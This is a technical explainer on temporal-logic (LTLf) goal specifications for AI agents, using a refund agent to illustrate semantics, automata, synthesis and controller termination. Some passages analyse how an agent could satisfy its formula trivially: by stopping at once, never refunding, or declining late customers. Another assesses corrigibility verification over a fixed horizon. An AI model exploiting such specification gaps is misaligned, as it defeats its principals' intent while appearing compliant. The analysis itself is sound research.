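# Temporal-logic goals over finite runs: what they guarantee about an AI agent

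## Stating an agent's goal as a formula over a finite run

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for making statements about order in time, such as that one event comes before another, that something never happens, or that every event of one kind is later followed by one of another kind. Computer scientists have used it since the late 1970s to specify how programs should behave. AI researchers use it to write goals for agents, which may be planning programs, robots, reinforcement learners or language models that act by calling software tools. A computer can determine whether a formula is true or false of the complete record of what an agent did.

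The approach is interesting for AI safety because a program, given a formula and a model of the agent's surroundings, can often check whether the agent will satisfy the formula, and can sometimes construct behaviour that is certain to satisfy it. But that certainty is relative to the formula and the model. It doesn't cover the choices people make beforehand about which facts about the world to record and what formula to write.

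Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for concurrent programs. Such programs, like operating systems, should ideally never stop, so LTL formulas describe infinite sequences. In the 1990s, researchers in automated planning (Bacchus and Kabanza in 1996, among others) adopted LTL for "temporally extended goals", which concern the whole course of a plan as well as its final state. Plans end, but for years planners and business-process modellers wrote LTL formulas about finite sequences with little discussion of what difference the ending made. In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* worked out what the finite version, LTLf, can and cannot express. LTLf suits most of what AI agents do. Many real tasks have a clear point of completion, after which the agent can stop, as Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) note in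 *Multi-Property Synthesis*. Researchers have since begun to use LTLf for infinite sequences too. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) gives a linear-time translation from LTL formulas already in a normal form into a logic built from LTLf formulas.

### From a run to a trace

A run is the finite sequence of an agent's states and actions from start to end. For example, a customer-service agent that handles refunds might be a language model with tools for looking up an order, asking a supervisor for approval, issuing a refund and messaging the customer. Its state includes the order database, the conversation so far and any pending request to the supervisor. Its actions are tool calls and replies.

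The goal is written in atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step of the run, because writing it in terms of whole databases would be impractical. Three are enough for the refund agent: *approve* (the supervisor approves a refund at this step), *refund* (the agent issues one) and *confirm* (the customer receives confirmation of a refund). *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) treats an atomic proposition as a function from a state and an action to true or false. For each step, the labelling function returns the set of propositions that are true there, and the sequence of these sets is the trace.

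So a run with thousands of database rows and a long conversation may shrink to this:

{approve}, {refund}, {confirm}

Everything else has gone. If the agent insulted the customer between the refund and the confirmation, the trace is the same.

The labelling function is ordinary software, and it can take some care to write. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a real counterpart of the refund agent, a retail assistant from the benchmark τ-bench. The assistant's written policy requires it to confirm the customer's identity before any task, and to send refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The paper's traces contain the inputs and outputs of each tool call and the state of the tools. The agent may open an order only if an earlier look-up by email returned no error, the order exists, and the user returned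 by the look-up owns it. A labelling function that marked the customer as authenticated whenever the agent *called* the look-up tool would count a failed look-up as a success. Checking the refund policy also requires the database, because the tool call contains only the account that will receive the money, and the order record shows whether the customer originally paid from that account.

### The formulas

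LTLf has a short grammar. A formula φ is one of the following, where p is any atomic proposition:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | X φ | φ₁ U φ₂

"Or" (∨) and "implies" (→) are abbreviations in the usual way. To say when a formula is true, number the steps of the trace from 0 to *last*. The rules are:

- p is true at step i if p belongs to the set at step i. Negation and conjunction work as in ordinary logic.
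- X φ ("next") is true at step i if there is a step i+1 and φ is true at it.
- φ₁ U φ₂ ("until") is true at step i if φ₂ is true at some step j, with i ≤ j ≤ last, and φ₁ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.
- F φ ("eventually") abbreviates *true* U φ, so it is true at step i if φ is true at step i or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F¬φ, so it is true at step i if φ is true at every step from i to last.

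A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. (Readers who go to the original should trust its formal definition of "until" over the sentence that introduces it, where De Giacomo and Vardi have the two arguments the wrong way round.)

Under these rules, "eventually" and "until" include the present step, and X φ is always false at the last step because there is no next step. Patrizi's lecture slides, *Planning for ltlf and ldlf Goals*, therefore include a second operator, weak next, defined as ¬X¬φ, which is true if there is no next step or φ is true at it. On infinite traces the two operators are equivalent.

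The refund agent has two rules. The approval rule is that no refund comes before approval:

(¬refund U approve) ∨ G ¬refund

The left half alone would be too strong, since "until" requires the approval to arrive at some point, even on a day when nobody deserves a refund. The right half lets through the runs with no refund. The confirmation rule is that the customer hears about every refund:

G(refund → F confirm)

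Both rules hold on the trace {approve}, {refund}, {confirm}. The approval rule holds with j = 0, because *approve* is true at step 0 and there are no earlier steps to check. For the confirmation rule, the implication is true by default at steps 0 and 2 because neither step has a refund. Step 1 has a refund, so *confirm* must be true at step 1 or later, and it is true at step 2.

Swapping the first two steps gives {refund}, {approve}, {confirm}. The approval rule is now false. The only approval is at step 1, so "until" requires that there be no refund at step 0, but there is one. That refund also makes G ¬refund false. The confirmation rule is still true because the refund at step 0 is followed by a confirmation at step 2.

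If the agent then issues a second refund, the run becomes {approve}, {refund}, {confirm}, {refund}. The confirmation rule is now false because no confirmation comes at or after step 3. The approval rule is still true because the approval at step 0 covers every refund for the rest of the run. Requiring a fresh approval for each refund takes a different, longer LTLf formula.

### From a formula to an automaton

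Checking a formula by going back and forth over a trace works once the trace is finished, but an agent in the middle of a run needs a check it can update at each step. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) provides this. It has finitely many states and reads a trace one step at a time. Its current state and the set of propositions true at that step determine its next state. Some states are accepting, and the DFA accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, which accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

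The translation splits each temporal operator into a part about the present step and a part about the rest of the trace. F φ is true now if φ is true now or F φ is true at the next step. G φ is true now if φ is true now and, if there is a next step, G φ is true there. φ₁ U φ₂ is true now if φ₂ is true now, or if φ₁ is true now and φ₁ U φ₂ is true at the next step. The translation starts from the whole formula, reads one step, and records what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy, making each distinct remainder a state.

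For the confirmation rule this goes quickly. At the start, the remainder is the formula G(refund → F confirm) itself. A step without a refund leaves that remainder as it was, and so does a step with both a refund and a confirmation. A step with a refund and no confirmation adds F confirm. From then on, a step with a confirmation removes the addition and any other step leaves it in place. A further refund only adds F confirm again, and it is there already. No other remainder ever comes up, so two states are enough. Call them *clear* and *owed*:

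| State | Step with confirm | Step with refund but no confirm | Step with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear (start, accepting) | clear | owed | clear |
| owed | clear | owed | owed |

*Clear* is accepting because a "G" formula requires nothing more once the run ends. *Owed* is not accepting because F confirm is still unsatisfied at that point. On {approve}, {refund}, {confirm}, {refund}, the machine starts in *clear*, moves to *clear*, *owed*, *clear* and *owed*, and rejects. It does not count refunds, so two refunds followed by one confirmation end in *clear*, as the formula specifies.

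Patrizi draws the automaton for a slightly stricter rule, G(refund → X F confirm), which requires the confirmation to come at a later step than the refund. That automaton also has two states. The two rules can differ on whether a run is acceptable only when a refund and a confirmation fall on the same step.

To translate an LTLf formula into a DFA, De Giacomo and Vardi first build an alternating automaton, a machine that can follow several branches at once and accepts only if all of them succeed. Its size is linear in that of the formula. Converting it to an ordinary nondeterministic automaton can increase the size exponentially, and making that automaton deterministic can do so again. The DFA may therefore be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though Patrizi points out that many formulas have small ones. The nondeterministic automaton is enough for checking whether some satisfying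 trace exists. Controlling an agent requires a deterministic one, because a nondeterministic automaton accepts if some sequence of guesses about the rest of the trace works out, and an agent has to act on the past alone. Some DFAs also have no equivalent LTLf formula. For example, a two-state DFA can check that a trace has even length, but no LTLf formula can.

### Violations that no continuation can repair

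The DFA for the approval rule has three states. It starts in *waiting*. An approval moves it to *approved*, and a refund without approval moves it to *violated*. The DFA never leaves either of these two states, so after an unapproved refund, nothing the agent does later in the run can make the formula true again.

Logicians call a property of this kind a safety property. In *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages*, Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022) define a set L of finite traces as a safety language if every trace outside L has a prefix all of whose extensions are also outside L, so no continuation can repair the violation. Conversely, L is a co-safety language if every trace in L has a prefix all of whose extensions are also in L. "The supervisor eventually approves", written F approve, is a co-safety property because once the approval arrives, the formula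 stays true however the run continues.

The confirmation rule belongs to neither kind. When the DFA is in *clear*, one more unconfirmed refund makes the formula false, and when it is in *owed*, one more confirmation makes it true, so only the end of the run settles whether the rule holds. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2014) classifies common business-process rules by the verdicts a prefix can support, and it includes both of the refund agent's rules under other names. The confirmation rule is called "response" and is only ever temporarily true or temporarily false. The approval rule is called "precedence". It starts out temporarily true and can become permanently true or permanently false.

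Another way to express safety properties in LTLf is to require that *every* non-empty prefix of the trace satisfy the formula. According to *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023), this captures every safety property that first-order logic can express. This requirement doesn't change the meaning of the approval rule, but it does change the confirmation rule. The prefix that ends with a refund must already contain the confirmation, so the agent has to refund and confirm in a single step.

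### One run, every run, and a share of runs

The usual model of an uncertain environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, including an initial state, a set of actions, and a probability distribution over the next state that depends only on the current state and action. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the labelling function in the definition and applies it to states alone, which makes little difference if the state records the last action. A strategy, called a policy in reinforcement learning, is a rule for choosing the agent's next action, possibly at random, given the history so far.

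With ordinary rewards, a policy that looks only at the current state is often good enough. But the truth of a temporal formula depends on the whole run, and Brozovich and colleagues observe that one usually cannot break such an objective into rewards for single steps. A refund agent that sees only the current request cannot tell whether an earlier refund is still unconfirmed. The DFA's state provides exactly the missing information, which in this example is a single bit.

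"The agent satisfies its specification" can mean at least three things. Suppose every customer is due a refund, the supervisor always approves, and the mail service rejects each message independently with probability 2%. The agent waits for approval, issues the refund, tries once to send the confirmation, and ends the run.

One claim is that *this run* satisfies the formula. If the message went through, both rules are true of the trace, and anyone with the log can verify this. The claim does not cover the agent's other runs.

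A much stronger claim is that *this strategy satisfies the formula on every run*. Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, call a strategy winning if, whatever choices the environment makes, the agent reaches a point where the trace so far satisfies the formula and it can stop. A formula is realizable if it has a winning strategy. The strategy that tries to send the message once is not winning, because the mail service may reject the message, and neither is one that tries three times. A strategy that never issues refunds wins trivially, because it satisfies both rules whatever the mail service does.

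The remaining claim is that *this policy satisfies the formula with probability p*. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from specifications, defines this probability as an average over the policy's runs, where a run counts as 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if not. With one attempt, p is 98%. With up to three, it is 1 − 0.02³, or 99.9992%. An agent that retries without limit gets its message through with probability 1, but even that doesn't guarantee success on every run, because it is still possible for every attempt to fail. These figures also assume that each attempt has a 2% chance of failing, regardless of whether earlier attempts failed. If failures come in clusters, as they do when a mail server goes down, three quick attempts are little more likely to succeed than one.

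### The argument from the formula to the agent

Suppose a developer has the strongest of these results, a proof that the strategy satisfies the formula on every run, and concludes that the agent does what its author wants. Written out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The propositions report the world correctly.
2. The environment behaves as assumed.
3. The strategy satisfies the formula.
4. The run covers the period that matters.
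5. The formula says what its author wants.

Therefore, the agent does what its author wants.

The argument looks valid. If the environment keeps to the assumptions, the proof applies and the trace satisfies the formula. If the propositions are also accurate, what holds in the trace holds in the world during the run. If the run is long enough and the formula is right, the author has what they wanted. If the result is a probability, the conclusion is probabilistic too. A mathematical proof directly supports only the third premise. The rest concern the world outside the model and a person's intentions, and each can fail while the other four hold.

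The labelling function can assign a proposition the wrong truth value. For example, it might set *confirm* to true when the mail service accepts a message that then bounces. According to *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025), much of the literature on temporal logic in reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can observe the propositions, perfectly or with some noise.

Assumptions about the environment can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. A proof that relies on the mail service accepting one message in three no longer applies during an outage. Treating the environment as an adversary avoids such assumptions, but Cao and colleagues object that real environments are rarely fully adversarial, and the extra caution may leave no strategy that satisfies the formula.

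The period that the run covers is easy to overlook. If the run ends when the agent closes the ticket, and the bank reverses the payment a week later, both rules are true of the run even though the customer does not have the money.

The two rules in the formula allow one approval to cover any number of refunds, and they allow an agent that never issues a refund. A shop would probably want neither. Adding more rules helps only with the omissions somebody has thought of, and Cao and colleagues remark that users may struggle to capture everything they want in a single specification.

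A false premise leaves the conclusion unsupported but doesn't show that it is false. For example, the agent might telephone the customer about the refund instead of writing. If the labelling function covers only messages, the trace violates the confirmation rule, even though the author may be happy with the call.

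## What changes when a run has an end

A guarantee about a run covers nothing after the run's last step. Premise 4, that the run covers the period that matters, therefore depends on where that step falls and who chooses it. Having a last step also changes, sometimes drastically, the meaning of formulas taken from LTL, where traces never end.

### Formulas at the last step

Suppose a shop wants its refund agent to write to a log at every step after the first, and a developer writes G(X log). This formula means what the shop wants on an infinite trace, but no finite trace satisfies it, because the last step has no next step and so X log is false there. Replacing X with the weak next operator, ¬X¬, fixes the formula. G(¬X¬log) requires a log entry at every step after the first but doesn't require another step after the last.

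Inconsistent notation makes this mistake easier. *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (Jacobs, Pérez and Schlehuber-Caissier, 2023) defines the file format that synthesis tools read. In it, plain X is the *weak* next and X[!] is the strong one. A developer who copies G(X log) from a paper where X is the strong next turns an unsatisfiable formula into a satisfiable one, and a syntax check won't catch the change because both formulas are valid input.

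Nested operators lose more of their meaning on finite runs. Let *check* be true when the agent looks for a stop message from its supervisor. In LTL, G F check means that the agent checks infinitely often, and F G check means that from some point on it checks at every step. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, both mean that *check* is true at the last step. G F check requires F check to hold at every step, including the last, where only a check at that step can satisfy it. Conversely, a check at the last step makes F check true at every step. F G check requires the agent to check at every step from some point to the end, and that point can be the last step. So an agent that works for a thousand steps and looks for the stop message only at the last one satisfies both formulas. The confirmation rule, G(refund → F confirm), does not reduce to a condition on the last step, because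 it requires F confirm only at steps where *refund* is true.

Some formulas can be satisfied only by infinite traces. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali give an example in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (2014). It requires that *a* happens at some point, that every *a* has a *b* at the same step or later, that every *b* likewise has an *a*, and that the two never happen together. A trace that alternates *a* and *b* forever satisfies the formula, but a finite trace can't, because its last *a* or *b* would need the other to follow. The paper also criticises a shortcut from the planning literature, which built the automaton for infinite traces, ran it on finite ones, and accepted a trace if the automaton stopped in an accepting state. For this formula, the shortcut accepts some finite traces, although none satisfies the formula.

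### Formulas that mean the same either way

Most everyday rules mean the same thing on finite runs as on infinite ones, which may be why researchers ignored the difference for so long. The 2014 paper makes this precise by extending a finite trace with an endless tail of steps in which a new proposition, *end*, is true and every other proposition is false. It calls a formula insensitive to infiniteness if, for every finite trace, the formula's LTLf value on the trace equals its LTL value on the extended one. Both of the refund agent's rules are insensitive, because the tail contains no refunds that could break a rule and no approvals or confirmations that could satisfy one the finite trace left unsatisfied. Combining insensitive formulas with "and", "or" and "not" always gives another insensitive formula, and an ordinary LTL reasoner can test any formula for the property. *First-order Temporal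 Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) extends the notion to formulas that quantify over objects, such as individual orders.

Of the 18 standard patterns in Declare, a rule language for business processes, 17 are insensitive. The exception is the rule that task *b* never comes immediately after task *a*. Written as G(a → X ¬b), it has a side effect on finite traces: *a* can't be the last task, because X requires some next step to exist. According to De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, none of the informal descriptions of the pattern mentioned this. (The paper prints an equivalence sign where the rule needs an implication. With the equivalence, the formula is false on every trace with an *end* tail, and the paper's repair by weak next doesn't work either.)

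An older approach in planning, used since Bacchus and Kabanza, is to repeat the last state forever and apply LTL to the resulting infinite run. Bauer and Haslum, in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* (2010), show that this agrees with direct finite-trace evaluation for every formula without a next operator. They defend it as a natural fit for classical planning, which assumes that only the agent's actions change the world. It fits less well when propositions describe actions, because if the last step is {refund}, repeating it means the agent issues refunds forever.

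The table gives the traces that satisfy four formulas under each treatment of the end.

| Formula | The trace just ends (LTLf) | Empty steps follow for ever | The last step repeats for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(refund → F confirm) | a confirmation at or after every refund | the same | the same |
| G log | *log* at every step | none | *log* at every step |
| G F check | *check* at the last step | none | *check* at the last step |
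| G(X log) | none | none | *log* at the last step and every step after the first |

### Who ends the run

LTLf evaluates a finished trace regardless of who ended it. A language-model agent can typically declare itself done, its user can close the window, and its developer can cap the number of steps. Under the confirmation rule, the agent's task differs in each case.

If the agent decides when the run ends, it can satisfy the rule by stopping at once, because a single step in which it does nothing leaves the rule's automaton in the accepting state *clear*. Adding G(claim → F refund), where *claim* means that a customer asks for a refund they are due, doesn't help if the agent can quit before the first claim arrives. Adding F leave, where *leave* means that the customer ends the conversation, means the agent must continue until that happens, but then success depends on customers eventually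 leaving. Declare's software lets a process end only when every rule holds, so it would prevent a run from ending in *owed*, but it would still allow the run that stops at once.

If the customer can end the run at any moment, the formula has to be true at every moment. An agent that makes one tool call per step cannot refund and confirm in the same step, and the run could end between the two, so its only safe strategy is never to issue a refund.

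An agent that knows when a run will end can plan around the deadline. Suppose a run has exactly ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, and the mail service again rejects each message independently with probability 2%. A refund at step 6 leaves three attempts to send the message, at least one of which will almost certainly succeed. A refund at step 8 leaves one attempt and a 2% risk of violating the formula. A refund at step 9 leaves none, so a violation is certain. An agent trained to satisfy the formula therefore has a reason to turn down customers who arrive late, even though nobody wrote that into the rule. An agent that doesn't know the limit is in the same position as one whose customer can leave at any time.

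An agent that must stop can also rely on less. Suppose the mail service is certain to accept a message eventually, but with no deadline. An agent that may run indefinitely can keep trying until the message is accepted, but one that must stop at some point whatever happens can't count on this, because the service could reject every attempt before the agent stops and still accept a later one. *Synthesis with mandatory stop actions* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2021) proves that assumptions that something will eventually happen are useless to such agents, and that only the environment's safety properties still help. This also makes the problem computationally easier to solve.

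### Controllers that stop and controllers that run on

A synthesis tool computes a strategy from a formula, usually in the form of a finite-state controller that reads what the environment does and outputs the agent's next action. Bansal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces*, distinguish two designs. A terminating controller ends the run when it enters a terminal state, and the whole trace must satisfy the formula. A non-terminating controller runs forever, and it is correct if, whatever the environment does, *some* finite prefix of the resulting infinite trace satisfies the formula.

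The difference between terminating and non-terminating controllers hardly matters for a goal like F confirm, because once the formula is true it stays true. It matters a great deal for a prohibition like G ¬refund. Suppose a non-terminating controller does nothing at step 0 and issues a refund at every later step. It is correct by definition, because the prefix consisting of step 0 satisfies G ¬refund. A non-terminating controller guarantees nothing about its actions after the formula has been true once, and it has no signal that this has happened. A terminating controller guarantees that the formula is true when the controller stops and that it will take no further action.

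A developer whose controller doesn't terminate can run the formula's DFA alongside it and halt both as soon as the DFA accepts. This restores the guarantee, but for the confirmation rule it usually means halting after the first step.

The designs also differ in how hard they are to verify. To refute a terminating controller, a verifier needs one finite run that ends with the formula false. Bansal and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. To refute a non-terminating controller, the verifier needs an infinite run on which the formula is false at *every* prefix. An automaton that recognises such runs can need doubly exponentially many states, even if it is nondeterministic. A verifier can explore the automaton piece by piece without building all of it, but keeping track of its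 position takes exponential memory, and the problem is EXPSPACE-complete. That is exponentially harder than the corresponding problem for LTL, which is surprising because people adopted the finite-run logic partly for its simplicity.

These are worst cases, and a laptop could easily handle either one for two rules as short as the refund agent's. Still, Bansal and colleagues recommend terminating controllers. Computing a strategy is equally hard for both designs, so tool builders had seen little reason to prefer one, and most tools produced non-terminating controllers. Jacobs and colleagues adopted terminating controllers for SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for synthesis tools. They cite the easier verification and the natural expectation that a controller detects when its task is finished. In their format, the controller keeps an "alive" signal on until the run ends.

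### Harm after the last step

A controller that terminates can still cause problems after its run ends. Suppose the shop pays refunds from an account that holds €50, and the bank settles all queued payments at midnight. Nobody can add money before morning or cancel a queued payment. The agent's goal is F confirm ∧ G ¬overdrawn, so the customer must receive a confirmation and the account must never go below zero.

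At four in the afternoon a customer is due €80. The agent obtains approval, queues the payment, sends the confirmation and stops:

{approve}, {refund}, {confirm}

The account holds €50 at every step, so *overdrawn* is never true and the run satisfies the goal. At midnight the balance falls to −€30. Letting the agent run until midnight wouldn't have prevented the overdraft, which became unavoidable when the agent queued the payment.

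Repeating the last state forever would miss the problem, because that state has €50 in the account and classical planning assumes there are no outside changes such as the bank's midnight run. Bauer and Haslum mention a stricter option, which is to accept a plan only if the goal holds whatever happens afterwards. No plan for this goal would pass that test, because any account could later be overdrawn.

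A workable test lies in between and needs a model of what the environment can do after the agent stops. In the example, the agent may stop only if the queued payments total no more than the balance. Under this rule, it has to look ahead before queueing anything, because once it queues €80 it can never reach a state in which it may stop. The 2021 work on stop actions covers this kind of problem. Its agents have an LTLf goal to achieve before stopping and an LTL safety goal that must hold forever, including after they stop. The result depends on the accuracy of the model. If the model omits the midnight settlement, the planner will approve the €80 refund.

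### LTLf+: infinite runs from finite formulas

A developer who cares about what happens after the agent finishes can describe the infinite trace directly. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) introduces a logic for this, LTLf+, which puts a quantifier over prefixes in front of an ordinary LTLf formula. There are four quantifiers, and developers can combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". Applied to the confirmation rule, they give very different requirements:

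| Quantifier | Prefixes that must satisfy the rule | What this requires of an endless refund service |
|---|---|---|
| ∃ | at least one | at some moment, no confirmation is outstanding |
| ∀ | every one | each refund has its confirmation in the same step |
| ∀∃ | infinitely many | every refund eventually gets a confirmation |
| ∃∀ | all but finitely many | from some point on, nothing is ever outstanding |

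The first row is the weak guarantee of the non-terminating controller, which is met as long as the first step contains no refund. The second row is what an agent must achieve if its customer can stop it at any time. In LTLf+ the developer must choose between the two in the formula, whereas LTLf leaves that choice to the definition of a correct controller. LTLf+ can also require something to happen infinitely often, which LTLf cannot do because its runs have a last step. For example, to require infinitely many checks for a stop message, the developer writes ∀∃ in front of a formula that is true when the prefix ends with a check.

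The overdraft goal becomes ∀(G ¬overdrawn) ∧ ∃(F confirm), evaluated over a trace that continues through midnight and every later night while the agent is idle. The €80 refund now violates this goal.

LTLf+ can express exactly the properties that LTL can, but there was no known procedure for translating one into the other until 2026, when *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* gave a translation from LTL to LTLf+. Putting a formula into the normal form that the translation requires can make it exponentially longer. The full conversion from LTL through LTLf+ to a deterministic automaton is still doubly exponential, which is asymptotically no worse than existing methods.

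*Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) covers the formulas that use only ∀ and ∃, such as the overdraft goal. Their automata come almost directly from the finite-trace DFA. The construction makes accepting states permanent for ∃, since one good prefix is enough, and rejecting states permanent for ∀, since one bad prefix violates the formula. Finding a strategy from the combined automaton takes time linear in its size, and in the experiments synthesis ran about as fast as it does for plain LTLf. The fragment covers 25 of the 55 patterns in a well-known catalogue of specifications. It doesn't cover "every refund eventually gets a confirmation", which needs ∀∃.

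### What a fixed horizon buys

A verifier can also make an endless run finite by fixing a horizon, a number of steps after which checking stops. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies this to corrigibility, the property that an agent lets people shut it down, does not tamper with its off switch, and builds only successors that do the same. Without a horizon, no algorithm can decide for every agent and environment whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The proof takes an arbitrary computer program and builds an agent that runs the program, does nothing else in the meantime, and violates corrigibility if the program halts. An algorithm that could always detect future violations would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

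With a horizon of H steps, the question is decidable if each step takes bounded time and has finitely many outcomes, because a computer can check every possible run. The number of runs can be very large, about 10¹⁵ for 50 steps with two outcomes each. Nayebi makes a much stronger claim, that a randomised algorithm can settle the question in polynomial time. This is very hard to believe when the condition is the one in the proposition, a violation probability of exactly zero. Consider an agent that draws n random bits and misbehaves only if they satisfy a given logical formula with n variables. Its probability of misbehaving is zero exactly when the formula has no solution, so the algorithm would also solve an NP-complete problem, which most complexity theorists think no fast algorithm can do. Sampling supports a weaker claim. If 3,000 independent runs show no violation, the probability of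 a violation in any one run is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

Verification can also be decidable without a horizon. The impossibility proof depends on agents being able to run arbitrary programs. The controllers that Bansal and colleagues study have no limit on the length of their runs, but a verifier can still check them because they have finitely many states.

Nayebi's summary of the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, recommends verifying repeatedly over a short horizon. This works if each check comes early enough to prevent the problem it detects. In the overdraft example, a check that looks one hour ahead passes at four o'clock, before the agent queues the payment, and keeps passing until eleven. The next check detects the overdraft, but by then nobody can stop it. The horizon has to be longer than the delay between an irreversible action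 and its effect, so whoever chooses the horizon has to know that delay first.

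## Strategies that satisfy a formula whatever the environment does

A strategy that satisfies its formula on every run has to work whatever the supervisor, the customers and every outside system do at each step. Computer scientists model this as a game between the agent and its environment. *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2015) gives an algorithm that solves the game for any LTLf formula. It either returns a strategy that always wins or shows that none exists. Premise 3, that the strategy satisfies the formula, can therefore be proved, at least within the model.

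### Who sets each proposition, and in what order

The developer first divides the atomic propositions into those the agent sets and those the environment sets. For the refund agent, *refund* belongs to the agent and *approve* to the environment. *Confirm* could belong to either. If the agent sends confirmations by email and the mail service can reject them, the environment sets *confirm*. From here on, we assume that the agent confirms in an open chat window, which always works, so the agent sets *confirm* itself. The environment also sets a new proposition, *request*, which is true when a customer asks for something.

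At each step the agent chooses values for its propositions, and then the environment, knowing what the agent chose, chooses values for its own. A strategy is a function from the environment's choices so far to the agent's next choice. The function doesn't need the agent's own past choices as input because the strategy determines them. Synthesis is the task of computing a winning strategy, which exists exactly when the formula is realizable.

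The order of moves can decide whether a formula is realizable. G(refund ↔ approve) requires refunds at exactly the steps with an approval. An agent that moves second can ensure this by copying the environment's choice, but an agent that moves first can't, because the environment can see its choice and do the opposite. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard names, calling a controller that moves first a Moore machine and one that moves second a Mealy machine. De Giacomo and Vardi's definition of a strategy lets the agent see the environment's current choice, but their algorithm makes the agent move first, so for this formula it would miss a strategy that their definition permits. Later papers, including those of Weinhuber and colleagues and Cao and colleagues, have the agent move first throughout.

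### Solving the game

The algorithm works backwards from the accepting states of the formula's DFA:

1. Build the DFA.
2. Mark the accepting states as winning, since the agent can stop there.
3. Mark every state in which the agent has a choice that leads to a winning state whatever the environment chooses.
4. Repeat step 3 until it marks nothing new.

In symbols, let F be the set of accepting states, δ the DFA's transition function, Y a choice by the agent and X a choice by the environment. Then:

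Win₀ = F

Winᵢ₊₁ = Winᵢ ∪ {s : there is a Y such that, for every X, δ(s, X ∪ Y) is in Winᵢ}

Winᵢ contains the states from which the agent can be sure of finishing within i steps. The formula is realizable exactly when the algorithm eventually marks the start state. The agent's strategy is then to make, in each state, a choice that is certain to lead to a state the algorithm marked in an earlier round.

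The rule that every request is eventually confirmed, G(request → F confirm), has a DFA with the same two states as the confirmation rule, *clear* (accepting) and *owed*. A trace must have at least one step, so the game also needs a *start* state, with the same transitions as *clear* but not accepting. The algorithm first marks *clear* as winning. In the next round it marks *owed* and *start*, because from either state an agent that confirms reaches *clear* whether or not a request arrives at the same step. All three states are winning, so the formula is realizable.

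In the resulting strategy, the agent confirms at step 0, before it can know whether anybody has asked for anything, and then stops. A more sensible agent would wait and confirm only if a request arrives. That strategy also wins, but it can take two steps, and the algorithm always selects a choice that brings the guaranteed finish closer.

The result also depends on the exact formula. Suppose the developer uses the stricter rule G(request → X F confirm), which requires the confirmation to come at a later step than the request. If the environment makes a request at every step, then whenever the agent stops, there is no later step in which to confirm the last request. The formula is therefore unrealizable.

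The second case is a goal that most shops would consider modest: the agent eventually issues a refund, and never before approval. As a formula this is F refund ∧ (¬refund U approve). Its DFA has four states:

| State | Approval and refund | Approval only | Refund only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting (start) | refunded | approved | violated | waiting |
| approved | refunded | approved | refunded | approved |
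| refunded (accepting) | refunded | refunded | refunded | refunded |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The algorithm marks *refunded*, and then *approved*, where the agent only has to issue the refund. It can't mark *waiting*, because the environment can withhold approval there. The game then moves to *violated* if the agent issues a refund and stays in *waiting* if it doesn't. The agent can't win from *violated*, so the algorithm stops with the start state unmarked. The goal is unrealizable because approval may never come.

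Li and colleagues note that in these games every state is winning for either the agent or the environment. If a formula is unrealizable, the environment therefore has a strategy that defeats every possible agent. Here that strategy is "never approve", so the developer can see that the difficulty is the formula's dependence on approval.

### What the theorem guarantees

Written out with its quantifiers, realizability of a formula φ means:

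There is a strategy g such that, for every infinite sequence of environment choices, the trace up to some step k satisfies φ.

De Giacomo and Vardi proved that, when the agent moves first, this holds if and only if the start state is in the winning set, and that every strategy read off as above is such a g. The strategy comes first in the statement, so a single strategy must work against every environment, without the agent knowing which one it faces. The stopping step comes last, so it may differ from run to run. The extracted strategy still finishes in fewer steps than the DFA has states, because each round before the last marks at least one new state. So if an agent can guarantee success against an unrestricted environment, it can guarantee it by a deadline.

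The theorem assumes that the agent sees everything the environment does. If the refund agent can't read the log where approvals are recorded, it can't tell *waiting* from *approved*, so it can't safely issue a refund even after an approval. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) handles such agents by playing the game on belief states, which record the situations compatible with what the agent has observed.

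It also assumes that whatever the agent sets comes true. If the payment system can fail after the agent orders a refund, *refund* should belong to the environment. A proof that gives it to the agent holds only if every refund the agent orders goes through. The division between agent and environment can be quite artificial. In one benchmark in *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026), an agent drives between locations and changes flat tyres. The environment controls only whether a move causes a flat. The agent formally chooses the car's location, and the formula requires that choice to follow the rules of motion. This is legitimate, but it puts the physics into the same formula as the goal, and the theorem doesn't establish that the physics is right.

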